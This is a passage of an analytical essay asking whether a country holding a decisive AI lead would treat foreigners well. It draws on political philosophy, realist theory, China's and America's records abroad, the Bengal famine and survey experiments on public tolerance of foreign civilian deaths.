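The theory also gives foreigners reason to fear an autocratic hegemon. Its leader would want land, mines, companies and other assets to share among a small group of supporters. The 2003 book therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will fight for spoils, while leaders with large ones will fight for changes in policy. An autocracy would be more likely than a democracy to take foreigners' property, but less likely to choose their ruler.

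### Mill on governing a distant people

Even voters who wanted to treat foreigners well would need to know what was happening to them. In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill asks how a free country such as Britain should govern India. He thought that putting a minister in charge and making him answer to Parliament was about the worst method available, though it seemed the obvious one to many people. He argued that responsibility to the people one governs is the best security for good government, but responsibility to somebody else is "as likely to produce evil as good".

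Mill blamed this partly on ignorance. The British public could not see what made Indians prosperous or poor, so it might not credit a government of India for ruling well or notice if it ruled badly. When the public did take an interest, it usually interfered in the wrong place. Mill's example is the demand for Bible lessons in Indian government schools. British Protestants thought this was fair because attendance was voluntary, but Mill expected Indians to take it as proof that the state meant to convert their children.

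Mill also thought the wrong people had the voters' attention. British settlers in India had friends at home and access to the press, and ministers found it easier to give in to them than to protect Indians from them. He compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where the Spanish government tried, without much success, to protect the native population from the settlers. Mill doubted it would have tried if it had been accountable to Spanish public opinion. Even campaigns on behalf of Indians could go wrong, because the Indians who could make themselves heard in London were deposed rulers and privileged landholders, while the people they had oppressed had no advocate.

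He allowed that answering to Parliament had one real benefit, publicity. Officials behave better if they may have to defend themselves in public, even if only one or two people in the audience understand the subject.

Britain's record on slavery partly fits this account, since Parliament compensated the slave owners, who had friends in London, and not the people they had enslaved. But the campaign against apprenticeship shows that distant voters can sometimes recognise and correct an abuse. It helped that the abuse was easy to understand and that some campaigners had travelled to the West Indies to collect evidence.

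Mill supported continued British rule in India. He believed that Canada and Australia were ready to govern themselves but that India was not, and he thought despotism was legitimate there if it helped the population to advance. He wanted to keep British politicians at a distance and leave governing to trained officials who would spend their careers in the country. The East India Company had provided such officials until Parliament ended its rule in 1858. Mill, who had worked for the Company for 35 years, regretted the change.

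This does not solve the problem he had identified. Career officials would know more than British voters, but they would be no more answerable to Indians, who could not remove them. India remained under British rule until 1947, four years after the Bengal famine.

The same difficulty would arise if a hegemon had an expert agency or an AI system enforce worldwide AI safety rules and kept its own voters from interfering. Either might be far better informed than any colonial official, but the people living under its rules still could not dismiss it.

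Mill's point about ignorance has less force against a hegemon that only forbids a few things, such as engineered pathogens, because forbidding them takes less local knowledge than running a country. Voters can also find out far more about distant places than they could in 1861. His point about who gets a hearing still applies. A hegemon's own companies and citizens abroad can lobby its politicians, and the citizens can also vote, while the people they deal with can do much less.

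### Who has a right to a say

Mill and the political scientists predict that foreigners will be worse off. Some philosophers argue instead that foreigners have a right to a say over this kind of power, however well it treats them. These philosophers disagree about what creates the right.

Voting cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on the question. In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the usual criteria, such as living in the same territory, matter only because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. This reasoning leads to the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

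Goodin then argued that the principle comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. Nobody can say in advance whom a decision will affect, since that depends on which options reach the agenda and which one wins. The electorate would therefore have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Grant and Keohane's example of petrol buyers and OPEC shows why many people find this conclusion absurd. Goodin accepted it in principle but also considered more practical substitutes, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

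The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say to everyone a decision binds or coerces. When the American central bank raises interest rates, it may hurt borrowers in Ghana, but it does not bind or coerce them, so the principle gives them no say. In 2008, Arash Abizadeh applied a principle of this kind to borders. He argued that a state that guards its border with force coerces the foreigners it keeps out as well as its own citizens. It therefore owes both groups a democratic justification, he concluded, and has no right to set its border policy alone.

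David Miller replied that a border usually prevents people from doing something rather than coercing them. Coercion forces a person to do a particular thing, while prevention closes off one option and leaves others open. Miller thinks a state needs good reasons to keep someone out, but that being kept out does not entitle that person to a vote. He also objects more generally to enlarging the electorate, because democracy works best when citizens trust each other enough to compromise, and a worldwide electorate would have little of that trust.

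An AI hegemon might act in ways that fall into different categories under these distinctions. If its companies drove foreign firms out of business, it would affect people without coercing them. If it refused to sell chips to a neutral country, Miller could describe that as prevention at most, though less convincingly if the country had few other ways to prosper. But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. If that meant compulsory inspections backed by the threat of force, the hegemon would be coercing people, and even the narrower principle would support their claim to a say.

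Someone who thinks foreigners have no claim over American interest rates can therefore still object to a hegemon that gives orders to people abroad. It is less clear what the hegemon would owe those people. It might owe them a justification, or negotiations with their governments, but not a vote in its elections.

### A hegemon that never interferes

Suppose a hegemon gave no orders. It could disable any army or power grid in the world, but had never done so and had no plans to. The two principles barely apply to this case, because they concern decisions and the hegemon has not made one.

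Philip Pettit's theory of freedom applies to this question. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. Even if a master never gives a harsh order, his slave does as he likes only because the master allows it, and the slave has good reason to keep him in a good mood.

Pettit later extended the idea to relations between peoples in *Just Freedom* (2014), which proposes a "straight talk" test. A people passes if it can speak frankly to other peoples, without fear or deference. A small country facing the hegemon would fail this test. Its diplomats might drop a demand before anyone had threatened them, and observers could mistake their silence for agreement. The hegemon would still have its power even if it behaved well, so Pettit's approach calls for outside checks, such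 as international institutions and alliances among weaker states.

The usual reply is that what matters is how people are treated. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is so much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours that he could easily rule them, but who hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer denies that the giant makes his neighbours any less free, because there is almost no chance that he will interfere with them. People who care mainly about welfare can add that a hegemon might do a great deal of good. If its medicines save a child from malaria, the parents have gained something enormously valuable, which few would give up for a more equal distribution of power.

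This is a good reply as long as the giant's character stays the same, but a democratic hegemon would change leaders every few years. Suppose each administration had a 98 per cent chance of leaving foreigners alone, regardless of what the others had done. Over a century, or 25 four-year terms, the chance that all of them would do so is about 60 per cent (0.98^25), so the chance of at least one abuse is about 40 per cent.

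The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, and elections might also cut an abuse short. Still, people who care only about good treatment have a reason to worry about unchecked power, because one government's kindness is weak evidence of how its successors will behave.

The concept of domination is less useful for choosing between possible hegemons. An autocracy with the same unchecked power would also dominate foreigners, so the choice would again depend on how each was likely to use that power.

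### What the AI debate offers a non-citizen

In 2025, a writer who was neither American nor Chinese posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. The post compares what life would be like for a non-citizen with AGI under the Chinese Communist Party and with AGI under the United States government. The writer did not find it obvious which side to support.

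Several commenters repeated the argument from error correction, and one of them expected the world to learn more about reckless decisions in the United States than about those in China. Another commenter objected that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are.

The argument is persuasive for dangers that Americans share with everyone else. If an American laboratory were about to lose control of its AI, American reporters and voters would have strong reason to object, and foreigners would benefit too. The argument is much less persuasive when Americans would gain from something that harms foreigners, as in the example of the $20 million concession.

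Other replies compared the two countries' values. One commenter suggested that Chinese leaders might regard their philosophy as suitable for China and leave other countries to their own, whereas Americans tend to think democracy is right for everyone. The commenter found American ideals more attractive but thought they made world domination by a single power more likely. Another saw much the same contrast but argued that a tradition of equal rights for all people at least gives outsiders something to appeal to, even if the American government often acts for other reasons and comes up with altruistic ones afterward. Both could be right, since a belief in universal rights can motivate a government to help foreigners and also to overrule them.

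One commenter pointed out that people in Nigeria, Chile or Vietnam have relatives, or at least people of similar heritage, living in the United States. Immigrants who become citizens can exert influence by voting and lobbying. But a large and wealthy diaspora will get more attention than a small one, and emigrants may want something quite different from the people who stayed behind. Mill noticed the same problem with the Indians who reached London.

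Others questioned the comparison between American and Chinese AGI. One pointed out that people who call Chinese AGI worse seldom say for whom. Another pointed out that most of these people are American citizens or could become citizens, so they would expect to have a say. A third doubted that anyone faces a choice between AGI in one country and in the other. In practice, the choice is more often whether China gets AGI a few months after the United States or somewhat later. A non-citizen who preferred an American lead to a Chinese one might still prefer a short lead to a decisive one.

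*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, the 2026 reply to Amodei, is more hostile to the American side. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression in China. It judges the two countries by their aggression abroad rather than by autocracy at home, so it lists American actions from the invasion of Vietnam to the seizure of Venezuela's president and concludes that China is more trustworthy abroad than the United States.

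Foreigners are right to care more about a country's aggression than about its constitution. But if the winning-coalition theory is even partly correct, a country's domestic politics affect what its government wants from other countries, even if they do not make the country peaceful.

The essay's comparison also doesn't account for differences in opportunity. The United States has been able to use force almost anywhere in the world for decades, while for most of that time China could not, and it risked American opposition even close to home. China has not always shown restraint towards weaker neighbours. It invaded Vietnam in 1979 and has used its coastguard to press its claims in the South China Sea. China may therefore have intervened less often because of restraint, weakness or both, and a decisive AI lead would remove the weakness.

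## The view that power and need matter more than elections

Some people think outsiders can learn very little from a powerful country's constitution about how it will treat them. They expect any dominant state, democratic or not, to pursue its needs as far as its power allows. If they are right, foreigners should worry less about which country wins the AI race than about how large its lead is and what it wants from them.

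### Why realists distrust unchecked power

Realists in international relations start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to judge other states by the harm they could do. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), applied this to the United States after the Soviet collapse. The American founders had warned against power without checks and balances at home, and Waltz saw no reason to think it safer between countries. He wrote that unbalanced power is a potential danger to others "whoever wields it". The dominant state may sincerely believe that it acts for peace and justice, but it will define those words to its own liking.

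Like Doyle, Waltz thought democracy could even create a danger, because citizens who regard undemocratic countries as bad no matter how those countries behave may go to war to make them democratic.

Christopher Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, concluded that "there are no benevolent hegemons" and argued that other states can take little comfort from a hegemon's good intentions. A state that misjudges one of several great powers can look for allies among the rest. Misjudging the only great power is far more dangerous, so prudent governments pay attention to what it could do, especially since its intentions may change with its next leader.

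Both writers doubt that institutions restrain a victor as much as Ikenberry believes. Waltz argued that powerful states keep institutions going only while they find them useful. In 1971 the Nixon administration decided that the postwar monetary system no longer suited the United States and, without consulting its allies, stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Layne was just as sceptical about the consultations that, in Risse-Kappen's account, gave West Europeans real influence. He quoted Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, who in 1952 wanted a way to communicate with them "without limiting U.S. freedom of action unduly".

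Realists have a poor record of predicting how other states would respond to American dominance. Waltz expected them to restore a balance of power, though he could not say when. No military coalition against the United States has formed. Layne blamed the delay partly on internal problems in Russia, China, Germany and Japan, and partly on the difficulty of opposing an established hegemon. He also reported, but did not accept, the view that the major powers did not feel threatened, because the United States did not need to seize territory to become richer and most of them had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. Neither reason depends on American democracy, and a decisive AI lead might make the nuclear weapons useless.

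Cold War Europe is a better case for the other side, because two superpowers led rival alliances there at the same time. According to Ikenberry's summary, the historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks habits of democracy and reciprocity made the American empire fundamentally different from the Soviet one. American troops left France when it withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go, whereas Soviet tanks crushed Hungary's attempt to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956. A realist could answer that Washington needed willing allies, but Moscow needed allies too. The contrast is good evidence that a superpower's politics affect how it treats rich and useful partners, but weaker evidence about how it treats poor countries.

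Waltz also gave a reason to think domestic politics matter. He argued that a state's policy is fairly constant when it faces a constant threat, but can be capricious when it doesn't. His example was Bosnia, where the United States failed to act until Senator Bob Dole moved to make the war an issue in a presidential election. If outside pressure no longer determines what a state does, its leaders, lobbies and voters must. A larger AI lead would therefore make the hegemon's domestic politics more important to foreigners, even though foreigners would have no part in those politics.

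### The realist case about AI

People made the same case about AI on LessWrong in 2025 and 2026. One contributor argued that a Chinese victory would almost certainly concentrate power, while an American one was less likely to. Someone replied that how a country treated the world after gaining a decisive strategic advantage would depend more on the advantage and the country's needs than on which country it was, or even on its history.

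The first contributor's claim is reasonable if it is about power inside the winning country. But Americans could keep sharing power among themselves while people in Kenya had no share in it.

Another contributor argued that if one person controlled an AI strong enough to conquer the world, that person's character would matter most, and that the likely candidates within each country seemed to differ more from one another than the two countries did. This is plausible if the winning country stops being a democracy. If elections survive, they at least limit how long any one person holds that power.

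### China's record abroad

Warnings about a Chinese victory often combine separate fears. China might conquer other countries, become so rich that others copied its system, or make its own government impossible to overthrow. Conquest is the most serious of these for people outside China, and some commentators think there is little reason to expect it.

China's record gives this view real support. China acknowledges one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and has one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and a large network of allies. China spends 1.7 per cent of its national output on its armed forces, half the American share, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its land border disputes by compromise, often taking less than half of the contested territory. It has a much shorter record of covert coups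 than the United States, France or Russia, and it has not fought a full-scale war since 1979. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, thought culture helped explain this restraint, because Chinese leaders, unlike American ones, felt no duty to spread their values.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many governments invited American troops, so the number of bases is a better measure of reach than of aggression. China under Mao also supported communist insurgents who were trying to overthrow the governments of Burma, Malaya and Thailand by armed revolt rather than a coup.

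China has attacked a country it does not border, despite a popular claim that it never has. In the early fifteenth century a Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka and carried off a local ruler. Even if the claim were true, it would not be very reassuring, because a state could conquer most of Asia by attacking only its neighbours, since each conquest would give it new ones. Since 1949 China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam.

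Comparing death tolls does not settle the matter. American wars since 1949 have killed more people than Chinese ones, but China was much less able to fight far from home. China's wars near its own borders have been much deadlier than American wars near the United States, although that comparison leaves out the civil wars that followed American covert action in Latin America.

Taiwan is a harder problem for China's defenders. The Chinese government regards the island as part of China and the dispute as an unfinished civil war, so it would not describe an invasion as an attack on a foreign country. But Taiwan has 23 million people and its own elected government, and most Taiwanese do not want Beijing to rule them. A powerful state's promise to leave foreigners alone protects people much less if that state decides who counts as foreign.

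As its economic power has grown, China has also begun to use it to pressure other countries. It restricted imports of Australian barley and wine in 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. In 2021 it blocked goods from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Trade pressure is far milder than war, and the United States uses it constantly, but a realist would expect a country to apply such pressure as it gains the means.

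### Why a weak state's restraint is poor evidence

Even defenders of China's record have raised an awkward comparison with the United States. In 1895 the United States had a huge industrial economy and a small army that rarely left its own continent. By 1898 it had built a modern navy, though its constitution had not changed. That year it defeated Spain and took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam, and it then fought Filipinos who wanted independence.

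The United States had not looked harmless to Mexico, which had lost about half its territory to it in the 1840s. This makes the comparison with China closer, because the United States had also expanded over land before it had the means to expand overseas.

Peaceful behaviour by a weak state is hard to interpret. Suppose an observer thinks a country is equally likely to be restrained by nature or to be waiting until it is strong. A restrained country has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the peace over some period. A waiting one might have an 85 per cent chance while it is weak, because it would lose most fights, but only a 20 per cent chance once it is strong. Seeing the country keep the peace while weak would then raise the observer's confidence that it is restrained from 50 to only about 53 per cent, while seeing the same behaviour once it is strong would raise it to about 83 per cent. These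 figures are invented, but peace is weaker evidence of restraint whenever a waiting country is more likely to keep the peace while weak than while strong.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the country is only waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It keeps the peace while weak | 47% |
| It keeps the peace while strong | 17% |

By the same reasoning, China's past restraint does not show that it plans to use its power more aggressively later. Some people see proof of such a plan in a slogan associated with Deng Xiaoping, who led China in the 1980s, which advised the country to hide its strength and bide its time. But a sincerely peaceful country might also prefer not to alarm stronger rivals. China's past is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave after gaining a decisive AI lead.

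The United States' behaviour when it was strong is more informative. Between 1945 and 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. This counts only slightly in its favour, because the monopoly did not give it a decisive advantage. In 1946 it had only about nine bombs, and the Soviet army was in a strong position in Europe.

In June 2026 a LessWrong contributor from a country allied to the United States asked whether a Chinese victory would be much worse. Much of the answer concerned rogue AI, but it also mentioned American use of AI in wars and in hacking abroad. In the discussion that followed, the contributor also wondered whether AI could automate American sanctions. This might make it financially ruinous for people anywhere to oppose the American government. The United States has already imposed sanctions on officials of the International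 Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories.

The contributor still leaned slightly towards an American victory on these grounds, but could see why much of the world would not. The contributor cited a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide. The poll measures opinion of current governments and can't be used to predict how either would use a decisive lead, but it does make it hard for either country to claim that the rest of the world wants it to win.

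### Whether abundance would make a hegemon generous

A hegemon's needs give more reason for hope than its power does. If AI made a country so rich that it wanted nothing foreigners had, it would have less reason to rob them, and it could make them rich at little cost to itself.

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argued that a great expansion of productive capacity could open up futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. A 2024 article with the same title explains how this might change the incentives for conflict. Two countries dividing a fixed quantity of resources can gain only at each other's expense. If the total is about to grow a thousandfold, both can become far richer, and getting a decent share matters much more than getting the largest one.

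The mathematics is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose two countries each have half of today's resources, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally. The value of a new share to a country is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new holdings to its current ones, so its current holdings have a value of zero. Suppose also that a country that tries to take 90 per cent and fails ends up with what it has today.

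| | Total stays the same | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking half | 0 | 6.9 |
| Value of taking 90% | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Extra value of the larger share | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trying for 90% pays if the chance of failure is below | 100% | about 8% |

Growth does not reduce the reward for greed in this model, since the larger share is worth an extra 0.6 with or without growth. The article acknowledges this in a note and relies instead on the observation that most people care much more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a vast fortune. Growth does change how much a country could lose by fighting, which gives two well-matched countries a good reason to share. A hegemon with a decisive lead would be unlikely to fail, so its generosity would have to come from already having enough or from goodwill.

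If AI makes the world much richer, a small amount of generosity might be enough to make everyone rich. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that if output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same share as they do now, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggests that sharing about 1 per cent of world output fairly evenly might let everyone live in luxury. World output today is roughly $14,000 a person. Shared equally, 1 per cent of output would give everyone $14,000 a year if the economy were a hundred times larger, and $140,000 if it were a thousand times larger. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* likewise suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private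 charity, might be enough to make the poor very rich.

However, Shulman is mostly talking about citizens, who have some influence over their government or whose rulers are willing to keep sharing. A person in Bangladesh is not a citizen of the country that would own most of the machines. Shulman says that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that states could receive rights to use them partly according to population. Bangladesh would benefit from that arrangement, but only if the hegemon agreed.

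Helping poor people abroad is also fairly cheap already. *Why UBI won't save us from AI*, a discussion of universal basic income, criticizes the debate about AI and jobs for concentrating on rich economies while 800 million people remain in extreme poverty. It describes helping them as "actually fairly affordable". Rich countries have not done it, so a low price is evidently not enough to make them generous.

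On the other hand, a hegemon that gave away only a tiny share of its income could end extreme poverty if it grew rich enough and kept giving the same share. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If it grew a thousandfold and the United States gave away a tenth of one per cent of that output, each of those 800 million people could receive $37,500 a year.

### Whether leaving people free would become cheaper too

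A rich hegemon can easily afford small payments to people in other countries, but wealth does not always make it easier to leave those countries free. Leaving a country free means accepting that it may do something the hegemon dislikes or fears.

Some reasons for interference would probably fade. A state with abundant energy has less reason to install a friendly dictator for oil, and the $20 million concession in the earlier example would matter less to voters who were already rich. A state with excellent defences could also tolerate hostile neighbours. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a country can have far more resources than others without threatening their security, but calls for further work on this.

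Abundance could strengthen other reasons for a hegemon to control other countries. It would give small countries and private groups the means to build dangerous weapons or uncontrolled AI. Aschenbrenner's plan to enforce safety rules on the whole world is motivated by this fear, and a thousandfold increase in wealth would both increase the threat and let the hegemon send more inspectors. People who have satisfied their material wants may also care more about religion, national status or spreading their values. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

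Interference would also require less sacrifice from the hegemon's voters. Machines could do the fighting and surveillance, so voters would lose fewer relatives and pay a smaller part of their income. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt secure, though some contributors to the debate expect that a perfectly secure ruler might allow more dissent because it no longer posed a threat. Even then, people who were free only because the ruler allowed it would still be subject to domination in Pettit's terms.

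Shulman suggests emigration as one protection for people under bad governments, because even a nasty regime would lose little by letting them leave. This helps most when they have somewhere else to go, and moving abroad would not let them escape a hegemon whose power extends to every country.

Abundance therefore gives foreigners a fairly good chance of material comfort and a much less certain chance of independence.

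### What each view predicts

| Evidence | Democratic restraint carries over | Accountability stops at the border | Power and need decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reaction to foreign deaths | Voters object and leaders change course | Voters mostly ignore deaths that cost them nothing | Objections rarely stop a policy that serves an important interest |
| Conduct under rivalry | A democracy treats weaker states better than its autocratic rival does | It favours compliant rulers over elected governments that refuse it | Both rivals interfere where the other cannot stop them |
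| Conduct without a rival | Restraint continues | It still seeks favourable deals at foreigners' expense | It uses force more freely and less predictably |
| Legal rights abroad | Courts extend real protection to foreigners | Citizens keep much stronger rights than foreigners | Governments get round the law when it obstructs something important |
| Effect of an AI lead | The victor shares benefits and accepts limits | Citizens keep their protections while foreigners become more exposed | Any victor interferes more, except where it no longer needs or fears anything |

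## Whether voters and the press act on harm done to foreigners

Foreigners cannot vote out a hegemon's government, but its citizens sometimes act on their behalf, as British campaigners did against apprenticeship in the West Indies. To protect foreigners reliably, voters would have to learn of the harm in time and care enough to punish those responsible.

### Two decisions in ancient Athens

In the fifth century BC, the male citizens of Athens voted directly on war and peace, and their city ruled an empire of weaker Greek states. The historian Thucydides, who lived through Athens' war with Sparta, describes how the Athenians treated two cities that resisted them.

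Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC and surrendered the next year. The Athenian assembly, in anger, voted to kill all the city's adult men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many Athenians had begun to regret this, and Mytilenean envoys in Athens and their Athenian friends persuaded officials to hold a second debate. The politician Cleon defended the order and complained that a democracy is incapable of ruling other people. His opponent, Diodotus, deliberately set justice aside and argued that ordinary people in the subject cities tended to favour Athens, and that if Athens killed them along with their leaders, the next city to revolt would fight to the end. Diodotus won narrowly. A second ship left about a day after the first and arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the original order, but before he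 had carried it out.

This is a very fast example of democratic error correction, and it saved people who had no vote. It also took a lot of luck. Mytilene had people in Athens to speak for it, mercy happened to suit Athenian interests, and the first crew rowed slowly because they disliked their errand. The Athenians still executed the men they considered most responsible, as Cleon proposed, and gave most of the land to Athenian settlers. Thucydides puts the number executed at a little over 1,000, though some historians think this is a copying error.

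In 416 BC Athens, still a democracy, sent a force to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral, and demanded that it submit. The Athenian envoys told the island's leaders that justice is only worth discussing between parties of equal strength. When the Melians refused, the Athenians besieged them until they surrendered, then killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. Thucydides does not describe the assembly debating the punishment or reconsidering it.

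Diodotus's appeal to self-interest would have been harder to make for Melos, had anyone reopened the question, because the Athenian envoys thought that sparing a weak neutral would make Athens look afraid. Debate gave the Athenians a chance to change their minds, but it didn't give them a reason to care about the people whose fate they were deciding. It helped Mytilene that Athens wanted the goodwill of its other subjects, and a hegemon with a decisive AI lead might need very little goodwill.

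### The Bengal famine and Sen's claim about democracies

The Indian economist Amartya Sen, who was nine when famine struck Bengal in 1943, argued that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. A government that has to win elections and face a critical press has a strong incentive to prevent mass starvation, which is usually possible at modest cost if officials act early. A free press also tells them where people are going hungry. India has had serious food shortages since independence, but no famine on the scale of 1943, while China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions under a government that suppressed bad news. Possible exceptions include Malawi in 2002, where hunger killed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people under an elected government. Whether such cases contradict Sen's claim depends largely on how many deaths make a famine and which democracies count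 as functioning.

Britain was a democracy in 1943, when famine struck Bengal under its rule and killed between 2 and 3 million people, by most modern estimates. Sen does not regard this as a counterexample, since the people who starved could not vote out the government in London. Bengal had an elected ministry, but most adults could not vote for it, and it did not control the army or the shipping that large grain imports depended on. Parliament had postponed the general election because of the war, so British voters could not have removed the government that year either. They removed it in 1945, after a campaign that was mostly about life in Britain.

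#### What caused the famine

Historians still disagree about how much of the famine was political. The official inquiry of 1945 emphasised a shortage of rice. Japan had conquered Burma, which used to export rice to Bengal, and a cyclone and crop disease had damaged the late 1942 harvest. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen calculated that the supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He blamed wartime inflation, which pushed the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could pay. Critics, including the historian Mark Tauger, reply that the crop statistics Sen used were poor and greatly understated how much rice disease had destroyed.

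By almost all accounts, British policy made matters worse. Fearing a Japanese invasion, the authorities removed rice stocks and tens of thousands of boats from coastal districts, which hurt people who fished or traded by water. The authorities also prioritized feeding soldiers and workers in Calcutta's war industries. In the summer of 1943 the government of India asked London for 500,000 tons of grain, and the War Cabinet offered much less. Winston Churchill's critics attribute this to contempt for Indians. His defenders point to a severe shortage of ships and to the large shipments that arrived later.

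If the shortage was as bad as Tauger thinks, even a government answerable to Bengalis might have struggled to save everyone. But it would have had a strong reason to ask for ships sooner and to give villagers more priority relative to the war.

#### What The Statesman did

News of the famine was slow to influence London. Bengali newspapers had reported hunger for months, but they were under wartime censorship and had few readers in Britain. *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, had more influence. In August 1943 its editor, Ian Stephens, published photographs of starving people in the city's streets, and in October he attacked the government's failure in a series of editorials. Sen credits Stephens with forcing the famine onto the agenda in London. Also in October, a new viceroy, Archibald Wavell, took office, toured Calcutta and ordered the army to help distribute food.

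The press therefore did some of what Sen would expect, even for people without a vote. But it helped only after many had died, and epidemics went on killing the survivors well into 1944. It also took a British editor to make the case, which fits Mill's point about who gets a hearing in London.

### Survey experiments on foreign deaths

Famines and massacres are too rare and too different from one another to show how much voters usually care, so political scientists have run survey experiments. They give similar groups of people versions of a story that differ in one detail, so that any difference in the groups' answers can be attributed to that detail.

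*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports the best-known result, which is discouraging. In July 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had the polling company YouGov ask a representative sample of Americans about a modern version of the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American ship and kills 2,403 people, the toll at Pearl Harbor, and the United States invades. The war stalls, and the president can either march on Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. One group read that a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, another that it would kill 2 million, and a third that conventional bombing would kill 100,000.

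About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, five for every American soldier saved. At a hundred to one, support fell to about 48 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Many supporters of the bombing agreed that Iranian civilians bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government, which is a harsh standard for people living under a dictatorship.

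Other experiments have found more concern for foreigners. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 762 British and 1,273 American adults whether they would support a strike on a country about to build a nuclear weapon. Some were told that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. People were clearly less willing to attack a democracy, partly because they found it less threatening and partly because they thought attacking it would be more immoral. In *Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020), Tomz and Weeks found that people in Britain and the United States were also much less willing to attack a government that respected its citizens' rights.

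| Experiment | Version of the story | Share in favour of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, United States | Nuclear bomb kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| | Nuclear bomb kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
| | Conventional bombing kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Tomz and Weeks, Britain | Target is not a democracy | 34% |
| | Target is a democracy | 21% |
| Tomz and Weeks, United States | Target is not a democracy | 53% |
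| | Target is a democracy | 42% |

For *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (2019), Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four experiments with representative samples in Britain and the United States, varying how many foreign civilians a Western military operation would kill. More deaths reduced support in all four. The effect was moderate, and it hardly changed when the researchers described the victims in more human terms or changed the victims' religion.

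#### Why the results differ

Differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, sparing the civilians meant losing 20,000 American soldiers in a war that Iran had started. Johns and Davies did not ask people to sacrifice their own side's soldiers to reduce civilian deaths. Tomz and Weeks asked about starting a conflict, when nobody had yet died and there was less anger to overcome. Together, the experiments suggest that most people would rather not kill foreigners, but that many will accept it when the alternative is heavy losses on their own side.

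The wording of the questions matters too. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional bombing scenario with added questions about law and ethics. Most respondents thought deliberately bombing civilians was wrong, and fewer supported it when the survey raised these issues first. This gives some hope that public debate could restrain a government, although in a real war people would also be talking about revenge and the safety of the troops.

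Experiments in other countries have found similar attitudes. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found that large numbers of people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel were willing to use nuclear weapons if they seemed more effective than conventional ones. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States* (2025), by Lotem Bassan-Nygate and colleagues, repeated several experiments, including the one on attacking democracies, in seven countries including Brazil, India and Nigeria. It reports results broadly similar to the American ones.

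Mark Bell and Kai Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, found that Chinese citizens were also more reluctant to attack a democracy than an autocracy. This is the most awkward finding for advocates of a democratic hegemon. If people in democracies and autocracies have similar scruples, a democracy can only be safer for foreigners if its voters have more influence over foreign policy. They probably do, but none of these experiments measures how much more. People who disapprove of a bombing in a survey may still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices.

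AI could make voters more or less willing to tolerate harm to foreigners. If machines did the fighting, voters would less often have to choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers, the choice behind Sagan and Valentino's grim survey results. But voters might pay much less attention to a war in which none of their own people were dying.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The most recent test came in a real war, fought by an American military that was already using AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but a wall had separated it from the rest of the site since 2016 at the latest. Early reports put the number of dead between 165 and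 more than 175. The local prosecutor later put it at 156, including 120 children.

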